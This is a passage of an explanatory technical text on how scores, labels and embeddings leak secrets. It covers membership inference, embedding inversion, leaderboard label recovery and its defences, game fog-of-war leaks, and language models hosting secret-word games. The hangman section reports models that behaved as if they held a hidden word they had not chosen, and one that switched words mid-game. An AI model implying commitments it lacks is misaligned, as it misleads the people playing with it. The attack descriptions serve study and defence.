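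They estimated the target's distance from the decision boundary in two main ways. One starts from an input with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the target, looking for the closest point at which the label flips. The other adds random noise to many copies of the target and counts how many keep their label. The attacker classes the target as a member of the training data if its label stays the same under enough disturbance. The attacker sets that threshold by training a separate model on similar data, where the true members are known.

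The simplest possible attack does not disturb the input. It classes an example as a member if the model labels it correctly and as a non-member otherwise. Its accuracy is 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2, so it is 75% accurate against a model that correctly labels all of its training data and half of new data. Any worthwhile attack has to beat this baseline. The table shows the results for models trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), hospital records (Texas), shopping records (Purchase), location check-ins (Location) and census data (Adult). Half of the tested examples were members, so random guessing would score 50%.

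| Data | Baseline | Confidence scores | Labels under disturbance | Confidence scores with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% | 50.0% |
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 50.0% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 50.0% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% | 50.0% |

MemGuard is a defence that distorts the confidence scores but never changes the label. It made the attack that uses confidence scores no more accurate than guessing, but had no effect on the attack that uses only labels. On the census data, disturbing the inputs did not improve on the baseline.

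The size of the disturbance affects whether an unchanged label is evidence of membership. In tests on small photographs, attacks using rotations of 1 to 8 degrees or shifts of one or two pixels beat the baseline. Smaller disturbances rarely changed the label of any photograph, so an unchanged label after a negligible rotation is no evidence of membership. Larger ones often changed the labels of members and non-members alike.

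Matching the confidence attack on these photographs took about 2,500 queries per image, which the researchers priced at roughly 25 cents. With fewer than 100 queries, they still beat the baseline by four percentage points. Their models had trained on small datasets and memorised much of them, which makes any such attack easier. The attacks weakened as the training sets grew.

### Later attacks on labels

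These results established that labels alone can leak membership, but average accuracy overstates what an attacker can do when members are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data. An attack that identifies 90% of members and wrongly flags 20% of non-members has an average accuracy of 85% on a balanced test. Among these 10,000 candidates, it would flag 2,070, of whom only 90 were members. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) found that existing label-only attacks were ineffective when false positives had to be rare. Their own attack did better, but it required the attacker to insert poisoned examples into the training data.

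By 2026 researchers had a label-only attack that could work under this stricter test, at least on unusual examples. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) applied one to a model protected by HAMP, a defence that hides differences in confidence. The attack identified 28.5% of members and wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. At those rates, it would flag about 38 of the same 10,000 candidates, roughly three-quarters of them correctly. However, the members in this test were deliberately mislabelled training examples. A model is unlikely to reproduce a wrong label unless it has memorised it, so ordinary records should be harder to detect.

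Another improvement is to account for easy examples. A clear photograph of a cat may keep its label under heavy disturbance whether or not the model trained on it, so an attacker who uses a single threshold for all photographs can mistake easy examples for memorised ones. To apply Bayes' rule, the attacker needs P(no change | non-member) for the particular photograph. The label-only attack in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) therefore measures the same example's distance on several reference models and checks whether the target model's distance is unusual. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes concentrating on examples near the boundary for a similar reason, although its attacks use confidence scores. If a reference model is not confident about such an example, the target model's confidence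 more plausibly comes from memorisation.

Newer attacks also need fewer queries. The attack with reference models saves queries by moving each example in one fixed direction instead of searching for the nearest point on the boundary. *XposedMIA* (2026) describes an attack that needs about 10 to 50 queries per example, and another, *OSLO* (2024), that needs a single label. A limit of a few hundred queries per customer would have hampered the 2020 boundary attack but offers little protection against these newer attacks.

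For a language model, which outputs text instead of one label from a short list, "label-only" means that the attacker sees the generated text but no probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier label-only attacks worked well on the data used to fine-tune a model, the smaller set that adapts it to a particular use, but barely worked on the much larger original training data. The paper's own method, PETAL, uses token-by-token similarity of meaning in place of the missing probabilities. On five open models, it performed about as well as advanced attacks that can see the logits. This shows that hiding the logits offers little protection against such attacks, but it doesn't show how reliably either kind of attack can tell whether a given text was in the training data.

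*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) tests whether a model's training data included information about an entity, whereas earlier label-only methods test for one exact text. The paper considers the entity test closer to real concerns about privacy and copyright. A person who wants to know whether a model trained on information about them may not know which documents contained it.

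## Scores that identify a hidden answer

Many interfaces return a number with several decimals rather than a label with only a few possible values, and one such number can rule out almost every possible secret. David Turner's daily word game Semantle is a good example because its scores come from a public set of embeddings.

The player tries to guess a hidden word, and the game scores each guess by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the hidden word's, multiplied by 100 and rounded to two decimals. Each embedding is a list of 300 numbers that Google computed from news articles using word2vec, an early method that gives similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. Words used in similar contexts can have different meanings, so "love" and "hate" often get similar scores.

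According to Semantle's rules page, a score of 100 wins, the lowest score in practice is around −34, and players should expect to make dozens of guesses. A reader of the blog Language Hat found the hidden word on guess 84 and called it "pretty much a lucky guess".

### What one score rules out

Cosine similarity ignores length, so we can scale every embedding to length 1. The distance between a guess g and the answer t then depends only on their similarity:

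|t − g|² = 2 − 2 cos(t, g)

A displayed score of 25.00 means the cosine is between 0.24995 and 0.25005. The answer therefore lies 1.22474 ± 0.00004 from the guess, in a very thin shell around it. A computer with the same embeddings can compute each listed word's score against the guess and discard the words outside the shell.

Suppose the answer is equally likely to be any of about 97,000 single English words, so the starting uncertainty is log₂ 97,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. The best opening guess, "tabula", leaves about 22.5 candidates on average. The average remaining uncertainty is then at most log₂ 22.5 ≈ 4.5 bits, so the first score leaks at least 12 bits on average.

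A well-chosen second guess always reduces the candidates to one word, so the third guess wins. No strategy can always win in two guesses, because the first guess can receive only about 13,400 different scores, from −34 to 100, which is too few to distinguish 97,000 words. In practice the choice of opening guesses matters little, and two arbitrary ones often isolate the answer. Two scores are often enough, even in a space with 300 dimensions, because the answer must be one of the known words and hardly any of them match both scores. Locating an arbitrary point from its similarities to known points could take 300 measurements.

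The guarantee of three guesses depends on having the exact embeddings that the game uses and on the list of candidates. Turner explains in the Semantle FAQ that he made the real, shorter list by taking 5,000 of the "most popular" English words, removing those with capitals or hyphens and a few very common ones such as "and", and shuffling the rest. If those words were spread around "tabula" in the same way as the full 97,000, the first score would leave only about two candidates on average. A longer list makes little difference. The programmer fkodom published a solver that searches about 150,000 words and wins in roughly three turns on average, though over only a handful of games.

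### Three numbers displayed before the first guess

Semantle also reveals information about the answer before the player types anything. Above the input box, it displays the answer's similarity to its nearest, tenth-nearest and thousandth-nearest words. A player can use these figures to judge whether the answer has closely related words that would be useful intermediate guesses.

The three numbers can also identify the answer. Anyone with the embeddings can compute them for all 97,000 words in advance and look up the day's combination. The nearest word's similarity alone usually fits several candidates. Adding the tenth-nearest identifies the answer 98.4% of the time, and all three together identify it 99.998% of the time. Only two words in the list, "compiler" and "riverfront", share all three numbers (77.84, 53.86 and 26.58). A player who looked up any other combination would win on the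 first guess.

The three numbers identify the hidden word because each has thousands of possible values and the list has only 97,000 words, so two words rarely match on all three. The numbers don't describe the word's meaning. "Compiler" and "riverfront" have nothing in common except the spacing of their neighbours. The numbers are an overinformative answer, in the sense used earlier, because the designer meant to display them but presumably not to reveal the word.

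This lookup is more fragile than the method based on guesses. The solver has to rank neighbours from the same word list as the game, because one extra word near the answer can change which words rank tenth and thousandth. The 99.998% figure assumes that only single English words count. The game's rules describe a similar list, made up of lower-case words from "a very large English word list", but a solver with a slightly different list could find the wrong word.

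### Playing with less information

Even if a designer withholds the scores and shows only which guesses are closer to the answer, the order of the guesses still narrows the candidates.

Each comparison between two guesses cuts the space in half. If guess a is closer to the answer t than guess b, and all the embeddings have length 1, then

a · t > b · t, and therefore (a − b) · t > 0

The points that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here one that passes through the origin midway between a and b. On the made-up scales of cuteness and size from earlier, suppose "kitten" is at (9, 1) and "tiger" is at (3, 9). Scaled to length 1, they are about (0.99, 0.11) and (0.32, 0.95), and the difference is (0.68, −0.84). If "kitten" ranks above "tiger", "cat" at (8, 3.5) remains possible because 8 × 0.68 − 3.5 × 0.84 is positive. A word at (4,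 8) gives a negative result, so the solver can discard it.

A half-space excludes far less than a shell does, but the comparisons accumulate quickly because each new guess is compared with every earlier one. The tenth guess adds nine comparisons. Counting the possible orders gives a minimum number of guesses for this version of the game. Eight guesses can come in 8! = 40,320 different orders and nine in 362,880, so some answers among 97,000 words must take at least nine guesses to identify and a tenth to win. A real solver would need more if some orders fit many words and others fit none.

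The game is harder for a solver that uses a different embedding model from the game's. Two models will generally both give "kitten" a higher similarity to "cat" than to "carburettor", but their results differ on many closer comparisons. A solver that treated its own model's similarities as exact would soon discard the right answer. To avoid this, fkodom's program has a setting that accepts any word whose score is within, say, five points of the displayed one. That tolerance makes the shell about a thousand times thicker, so each guess excludes far fewer words.

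People are in a similar position, since they have a sense of what words mean but don't know the 300 numbers the game uses for each one. The score does little to hide the answer from someone with the same model, and most of the game's difficulty comes from not having that model.

### Recovering text from its embedding

Many companies store documents as embeddings in a vector database, often on another firm's servers, to search them by meaning. A company may send only the embeddings and keep the text to itself. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) point out in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that companies doing this often assume nobody can reconstruct a text from its embedding.

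A Semantle player sees only similarities to such an embedding, but enough of them can reveal the embedding itself. Each exact score gives one linear equation in the unknown coordinates, so the scores of 300 suitably different guesses would determine all 300 coordinates. Rounded scores would determine them approximately. An operator who hides the embeddings but reports precise similarities to any text a user submits may therefore be revealing the embeddings as well.

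Turning the numbers back into text is harder than finding a word in a list, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10¹²⁸ possible texts of 32 tokens, far too many to check. Early attempts recovered only an unordered collection of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered whole passages with a method called vec2text. It assumes the attacker has the embedding and can submit other texts to the encoder, the model that produced the embedding.

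Vec2text uses two language models. The first, trained on millions of examples, drafts a text from an embedding. The second receives the draft, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a new version whose embedding should be closer to the target. The attacker then embeds the new version and repeats the correction. Like a Semantle player, the attacker learns how far each guess is from the answer, but the difference between the embeddings also gives the direction.

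The corrections account for nearly all of the success. On 32-token passages from Wikipedia, the initial draft was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages word for word, and keeping several candidate texts at each round raised this to 92%. For text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI encoder of the time, the best result was 60.9% on web passages of about the same length. This fell to 8% on passages that averaged 81 tokens, though most of the words were still right.

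An attacker may not need to recover a text exactly to learn whom it describes. Morris and colleagues applied the method to hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. It recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. It did worse on specific medical terms, so a reconstruction could have the patient's name right but the diagnosis wrong.

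Vec2text needs a new pair of models for each encoder. Morris and colleagues trained theirs on 5 million passages, which took up to two days on four graphics processors, although the OpenAI embeddings would have cost only about $35. Later attacks needed less preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) trains a text generator once, on the attacker's own embeddings, and then learns a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. About 1,000 samples were enough to learn the map, including for OpenAI's encoders, but the attack recovered the text only approximately. The map matters for the lesson from Semantle because an attacker with enough examples can partly translate one encoder's embeddings into another's, even though the two encoders may disagree about individual comparisons.

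*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSinvert, a method that reconstructs text from its embedding without needing a separate model for each encoder. ZSinvert uses an ordinary language model to propose likely next tokens and keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are most similar to the target embedding. It then searches again among paraphrases of the best result. On embeddings of emails from the energy company Enron, this took about 30 seconds per email. One reconstruction was ungrammatical but mentioned St. Lucie, printing and a picture making money, all of which were in the original.

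Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 judged more than 80% of the Enron reconstructions to leak "any information" about the original email. This is a generous standard, since a correct topic could be enough. The result matters more as a test of a proposed defence. Morris and colleagues had found that adding random noise to each embedding at a level of 0.01 reduced vec2text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original value while making search only about 2% worse. Zhang and colleagues found that ZSinvert remained effective at that noise level, because it needs only a rough indication of which texts are closer to the original.

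*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a 2026 attack that needs no training and no leaked texts. Zero2Text learns the map between the two sets of embeddings from its queries during the attack. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, all the reconstruction attacks it compares still require either access to the encoder or a set of texts with their embeddings. A private encoder therefore makes an attack harder, but most companies use a commercial encoder that anyone can pay to query.

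Elaasar and Lopes tested whether newer commercial encoders resist the original method, vec2text. They trained it for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and for an encoder from Mistral, and compared both with GTR-base, the open encoder on which Morris and colleagues had reached 92%. The table gives the share of test texts, each 60 to 80 characters long, that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

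| Encoder | Health-related requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| Mistral | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI | 47.4% | 24.5% |

The newer encoders were easier to invert than the old one in this test. Each result comes from a single training run of a single attack, so the test doesn't show that the newer encoders are worse at protecting text in general. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and kept one candidate at a time, so their rates aren't comparable with the 92% from 2023. The attack recovered nearly half of the health-related texts. These were requests to a chatbot, not medical records, and many may have been easy to recover because they followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", but stored requests of this kind can still be sensitive.

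### Recovering test labels from a leaderboard

Machine-learning competitions publish test examples but keep the correct labels secret. A contestant submits predictions, and the organiser's server returns a score. The contestant can choose each set of predictions so that its score reveals something about the labels.

Many competitions use log-loss, the average of −ln p over the test examples, where p is the probability that the contestant gave to the correct label. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Suppose there are two examples, each labeled 0 or 1, and the contestant gives label 1 a probability of 2/3 on the first and 3/4 on the second.

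| Correct labels | Product of the probabilities | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 | 0.347 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | 0.693 |
| 1 and 0 | 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 | 0.896 |
| 0 and 0 | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | 1.242 |

The four losses are all different, so one score reveals both labels. If the contestant had submitted 2/3 for both examples, the two middle rows would have had the same loss, and the contestant could not have distinguished them from the score.

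Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, extend this to any number of labels with prime numbers. The contestant assigns each example a different prime q and submits q/(1 + q) as the probability of label 1. The primes 2 and 3 give the 2/3 and 3/4 in the table. For N examples,

e^(−N × loss) × (product of all the 1 + q) = product of the primes whose label is 1

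In the third row, e^(−2 × 0.896) is 1/6, and (1 + 2) × (1 + 3) is 12. Multiplying 1/6 by 12 gives 2, so only the example with the prime 2 has label 1. Every whole number has a unique factorisation into primes, so a single exact score would reveal every label in the test set. Real scores have limited precision, so the attacker has to recover the labels over several submissions.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes doing this in a real Kaggle competition. Contestants had to sort cervical scans into three treatment categories. During the first stage, the server reported the log-loss on all 512 test images and allowed five submissions a day.

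Whitehill probed a few images at a time, mostly six. He gave these images carefully spaced probabilities and assigned 1/3 to each category of every image he had yet to probe, which added a known amount to the loss. Six images have 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of labels, and a computer could check which set matched the score. After 98 rounds, he had all 512 labels without training a classifier or downloading the images. His loss was 0.00000, and he placed fourth among 848 contestants.

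The final ranking used a larger test set. Whitehill had information about only a quarter of it, and he dropped to 225th. He recommended that contests in general base their final evaluation on examples that no earlier score has covered. Kaggle commonly splits its test data this way. The split protects the prizes but not the public leaderboard, which employers and researchers may look at before the final ranking.

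Whitehill also simulated a server that scored a hidden quarter of 2,048 examples. He recovered an average of 93.6% of the scored labels when scores had five decimals, but only 38.8% when they had one, slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Kaggle used five decimals when Blum and Hardt examined its system two years earlier.

Adding noise to the score does not fully solve the problem either. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* that, for a broad class of loss functions, a single query can in principle reveal the labels at any noise level. In the log-loss version, however, the attacker needs unlimited numerical precision and computation that grows exponentially with the number of labels. Their earlier paper also gives an efficient attack that works on noisy scores at limited precision but uses more submissions.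 The same concern applies to any service that lets outsiders measure predictions against private records, not only to competitions.

Contestants can also leak the labels without meaning to. If someone tries many small changes and keeps those that improve the score, the final model will partly fit the chance features of that test set. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls this a slow information leak. Its example is ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems on abstract puzzles, whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024.

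### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reports less information. The server compares the loss of each new submission with the contestant's lowest so far. If the new loss is lower by more than a set margin, the server displays it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it displays the old best again.

Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the best loss so far is 0.30. Submissions with losses of 0.295 and 0.45 both leave the displayed score at 0.30, while one with a loss of 0.284 changes it to 0.28. The contestant can't learn from small changes in loss, up or down, because the server doesn't display them.

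An unchanged score still carries some information, as the unchanged results in the last section did. Blum and Hardt's proof works by limiting the total. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is η, the display can improve only about 1/η times. To reconstruct everything the server displayed over t submissions, it is enough to know when each improvement came and what the new score was. This takes at most

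(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits

With a margin of 0.01, a thousand submissions can reveal at most about 1,900 bits and a million can reveal at most about 2,900, so making a thousand times as many attempts raises the limit by only about half.

The margin has to suit the size of the test set. Whitehill's 512 labels with three categories contained 512 × log₂ 3 ≈ 811 bits, so a limit of 1,900 bits would not have ruled out full recovery. Blum and Hardt's theory suggests a margin roughly proportional to the inverse cube root of the number of test examples. For 512 examples, that is about 1/8, and 98 submissions could reveal at most 116 bits. Log-loss has no upper limit, so the organiser would first have to cap it and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. But a margin of 1/8 is far too coarse for most competitions, because contestants would see no reward for any improvement smaller than an eighth of the scale.

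Blum and Hardt therefore also designed a version without a fixed margin. It reports a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two submissions, so the threshold falls when the submissions make similar predictions. This version is more practical, but its statistical test is a rule of thumb because contestants choose later submissions based on earlier scores.

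They tested the Ladder against an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits many sets of random labels, keeps those that score slightly better than chance, and combines them by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages. In the simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. Under Kaggle's system, the attacker's public score improved rapidly, but the same submission was still no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels. The Ladder's score stayed close to the truth because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck.

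In theory, the Kaggle system's error under this attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by 10. The leading term in the Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, so it increases by a factor of about 1.26 over the same range. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can avoid some growth in error as the number of submissions increases.

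The Ladder seems to do little harm to honest contestants. Blum and Hardt used it to recompute the rankings of a real Kaggle competition from 1,785 submissions. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places on the final leaderboard and three changed places on the public one, and the differences were too small to be statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the result covers only ordinary use. The evidence that the Ladder stops an attack comes from the simulation and the proofs.

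The guarantee weakens if one person has many accounts, each with its own record to improve. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt had suggested attaching a Ladder to each place in the ranking instead, so that a new account doesn't start afresh.

A related problem affects benchmarks with several rankings, such as those that rank language models by accuracy, speed and value for money. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) notes that many more submissions can set a record on these benchmarks. Each record releases another score, so the test set becomes unreliable sooner. The paper proposes an extended version, the Frontier Ladder, for such benchmarks.

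## Where a game keeps its secret

Players can identify Semantle's hidden word from its scores, wherever the game stores the word. In other games, the secret leaks from the place where it is stored. A game can keep its hidden state on the player's machine, on a server or in a conversation with a language model, and each place exposes it differently.

### On the player's machine

Real-time strategy games such as StarCraft II hide much of the map under a fog of war. *OpenConflict* (Bursztein, Hamburg and colleagues, 2011) showed that each player's computer often held the full map and just didn't draw the hidden parts. Most of these games ran directly between the players' computers, with no server controlling the match, and each computer sent its whole state to the others.

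Their program, Kartograph, found the map by comparing snapshots of the game's memory. It looked for memory that stayed the same during ordinary play but changed when a unit explored new ground, because that memory probably held the map. In StarCraft II, this cut the memory to be searched from 850 megabytes to 1.3 megabytes. Kartograph could then show the player what was under the fog. The opponent couldn't detect it from a distance, because reading memory changes neither the game nor the network traffic.

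One fix is for each computer to request map data only when it needs to draw that part of the map. But the request reveals the player's position. If Alice's computer requests the contents of a few cells in the north-east corner from Bob's, Alice must have units nearby, and a cheating Bob can read the request as easily as the map.

Bursztein and colleagues solved this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. Alice's list contains the cells she can see, and Bob's contains the cells his units occupy.

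1. Bob picks a secret number k. A public function turns every cell into a number h, and the key for that cell is hᵏ.
2. Bob encrypts the details of each unit with the key for its cell, shuffles the encrypted pieces and sends them all to Alice.
3. For each cell she can see, Alice picks a random number r and sends hʳ. This looks random to Bob, so he can't tell which cell it stands for.
4. Bob raises the number to the power k and returns it. Alice undoes her own power r, which leaves hᵏ, the key for that cell.
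5. Alice tries her keys on the pieces. Those that open describe the units she is allowed to see, and the rest stay unreadable.

The arithmetic uses remainders, which makes it hard to work back from a power to the exponent. In a toy version with remainders after division by 23, suppose the cell's number is 4, Alice's r is 3 and Bob's k is 5. Alice computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. Bob computes 18⁵ and returns the remainder, 3. Alice undoes her power by raising 3 to the power 4, which leaves the key, 12. Bob gets the same key directly, because 4⁵ = 1,024 also leaves 12. The real protocol does the equivalent with points on an elliptic curve, using numbers far too large for anyone to find k by trial.

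Bob can still learn how many cells Alice can see by counting her requests, and Alice can estimate the size of Bob's army from the amount of encrypted data. Both can add chaff, meaning dummy requests and dummy pieces, so that the other side learns only an upper limit. Bob has to answer every dummy request, which takes extra computing time.

To estimate the computing time, Bursztein and colleagues analysed 1,000 StarCraft II matches between strong players, who rarely had more than 150 units or saw more than 4,500 cells. Merging neighbouring cells into larger tiles cut the number of requests to about a sixth. At the peak of a typical game, each synchronisation took 22 milliseconds on one processor core. Twenty synchronisations a second would therefore take 440 milliseconds of computing, divided between the two players' machines. A single synchronisation would have taken about 750 milliseconds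 with standard elliptic curves, so they chose a faster curve with weaker security, because a unit's position is useless once the match is over.

The protocol assumes that both players run the genuine program. A modified one could request keys for cells its player can't see, and Bob wouldn't notice because he can't read the requests.

Players sometimes don't need special software, because one of the game's own functions skips the visibility check. In 0 A.D., a free strategy game, this was the control group, a set of units that a player can jump to with a single command. As elexis reported in *[Information Leak] Identify enemy location with controlgroups*, a player could put an enemy unit in a control group while it was visible. After the unit had gone back into the fog, jumping to the group moved the camera to its exact position. The game did stop the camera from following an enemy unit into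 the fog, and it hid the unit's health. The developers fixed the control groups in version Alpha 18, but every new function that uses a unit's position can have the same flaw. The StarCraft II rally point had a similar one. OpenConflict would prevent both leaks, because the player's computer wouldn't have the hidden position.

### On a server

A server can hold the full state of a game and send each player only the part they are permitted to see. According to Riot Games, the server for its strategy game League of Legends withholds an enemy's position until a player's computer has to display it. Riot set out to do the same for its shooter VALORANT, where players used wallhacks, cheats that show opponents through walls. This is harder in a fast game because an opponent would appear late if the server waited until they had stepped fully into view. The server therefore has to send the position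 slightly early, and a cheat can exploit this early information.

Players can't read the server's memory, but the server's functions use the full game state, and some of them produce results that players can see. Suppose a player orders a building on a site under the fog, and the server refuses because an enemy building already stands there. The refusal reveals the enemy building even though the server never sent its position. If the server accepts the order, the player learns that the site is free.

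A Minecraft exploit called Nocom used a leak of this kind on the 2b2t server. The game divides its world into chunks and loads only those it needs, mostly the ones near players. PC Gamer's *Minecraft's most anarchic server brought to its knees by griefers* describes how a player could ask about a distant chunk and get a reply if anyone on the server had it loaded. A reply revealed that somebody was there. The group behind the exploit used it for about three years, recording these places and building a list of bases to attack.

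Developers can fix these leaks by making each function use only what the player calling it already knows. The Minecraft server could have replied only about chunks that the player had loaded. In the building example, the server could accept the order, then cancel it when the builder arrives and can see the obstacle. A developer can test such a function for noninterference by moving a hidden unit, repeating the same commands and checking that the player receives the same data.

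### In a language model's conversation

A language model that hosts a guessing game may have no secret to protect. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, studied this with hangman, where the host thinks of a word, displays a blank for each letter and fills them in as the player guesses letters. In an ordinary chat, the model works only from the conversation so far. It may pick a word in its hidden reasoning on the first turn, but if the service discards that reasoning before the next turn, the model can no longer access the word.

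This was visible in Google's Gemini 3, which displayed a summary of its reasoning. In a game in November 2025, it settled on "galaxy" and displayed six blanks. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the summary gave the secret word as "jungle", and the model replied that there was no A. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played on as if they had a word, and admitted only when asked directly that none was written down. A player could not have found clues to the word in their replies, because the word did not exist yet.

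Baldelli and colleagues also argue formally that a host that sees only the public conversation can't guarantee both of the properties a good host should have. The first, public underdetermination, means that at least two words still fit the conversation until the rules settle the word. The second, hidden-state consistency, means that every reply is the one a single fixed word would produce.

Suppose the display is "_ A _ E", and "game" and "cake" both still fit. The player guesses M. If the word is "game", the host has to fill in the M, and if it is "cake", the host has to say that there is no M. But the host's reply depends only on the conversation and the guess, which are the same in both cases:

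P(reply | conversation, guess, "game") = P(reply | conversation, guess, "cake")

Choosing the reply at random doesn't help the host. One probability distribution can't give two different replies a 100% chance each, so the host must sometimes be wrong for at least one of the words.

The argument works only if the conversation doesn't already determine the word. A host that always used the alphabetically first word that fits would be consistent without any memory, but anyone who knew the rule could work out the word. Real models are partly predictable in this way. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the word, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B most often gave "planet" and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B most often gave "python", so a player who knows which model is hosting can start with a good guess.

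To test consistency, the researchers played four turns and then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or one of four others that fitted the clues. A model passed if it had not given the word away earlier, confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four. The table shows how often four models passed in 50 games of Hangman each.

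| What the model has besides the conversation | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Best of four existing memory systems | 6% | 14% | 6% | 8% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, rewritten when the model chooses | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

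The existing memory systems failed because they store and retrieve only what the participants said, and nobody had said the secret word. Keeping all the earlier reasoning worked but used about ten times as much text as the other methods. Baldelli and colleagues therefore propose that the model keep private notes, usually under 100 tokens, and rewrite them after every turn. The notes can stay on the provider's server or pass through the customer's program in encrypted form.

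The same test was also run on a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a trainee asks about symptoms. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of the time without private notes and 96% of the time with notes rewritten after every turn. Qwen3 32B passed only 18% of the time with notes and often named the illness outright, which shows that a model may still disclose a secret stored in its private notes.

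### Committing to a word

Private notes also don't prove to the player that the host kept the same word throughout, but a cryptographic commitment can. In the November 2025 game, Gemini offered to restart and print a hash of its word at the beginning. A hash is easy to compute but hard to reverse. At the end, the host reveals the word, and the player computes its hash and checks that it matches the printed one. The host can't switch words midway because finding another word with the same hash is infeasible.

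The plain hash of an English word would be a poor commitment, because the player could hash every word in the dictionary and find the match. The host should add a long random string to the word before hashing and reveal both at the end. It must remember both until then, so it still needs private memory.

Bursztein and colleagues suggested using commitments to catch cheating in strategy games. Every ten seconds or so, each player's computer would send the others a signed hash of its recent actions. After the match, all players would upload a full record to a central server, which would check it against the hashes and the rules. Each computer would also commit at the start to the seed for its random numbers, so that the server could check whether the player had followed the set-intersection protocol. They only outlined this scheme, which would detect cheating after the match rather than prevent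 it.

### Talking around a secret word

In some games, a player has to show knowledge of a secret without revealing it. In the party game The Chameleon, everyone sees a list of words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret one. Each player says one word as a clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the vote is wrong, or by correctly guessing the secret word after being caught. The other players therefore need clues that they will recognise but the chameleon won't.

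In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had language models play this game with four players and 16 words. The table covers 100 games for each model, with the same model playing all four players.

| Model | Chameleon caught | Caught chameleon guesses the word | Others win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
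| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

The players would have done better to ignore the secret. If they gave meaningless clues and all voted for whoever spoke first, they would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time. The chameleon would then have to guess the secret word from 16 options, so the others would win 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23% of games.

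From the first clue alone, GPT-4.1 could name the secret word about 85% of the time, up from 1 in 16 without it. This is a min-entropy leakage of about 3.8 bits, out of the 4 bits needed to identify the word with certainty. All the clues together raised the model's success rate only to about 95%.

Karabag and colleagues proved that players can beat the 23% if they agree on a code beforehand. With 15 words and four players, each clue could stand for a set of words that includes the secret, with three fewer words than the set before. The chameleon doesn't know the secret, so it may remove that word from the set and be exposed at once. Whether or not this happens, the chameleon has to guess among three words. By their formula, the others win at least 33% of games. The real game has no such code, so the 33% is possible in principle but is not a target for a model using ordinary words.

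Telling a model to be more cryptic helped only a little. A caught Llama chameleon still guessed the word 68% of the time, down from 86%. Karabag and colleagues then changed the model's internal activity by adding a fixed set of numbers that they had found to correspond to revealing less. This reduced the figure to 48%, but the vaguer clues also made the chameleon harder to catch, and the other players won only 11% of games.

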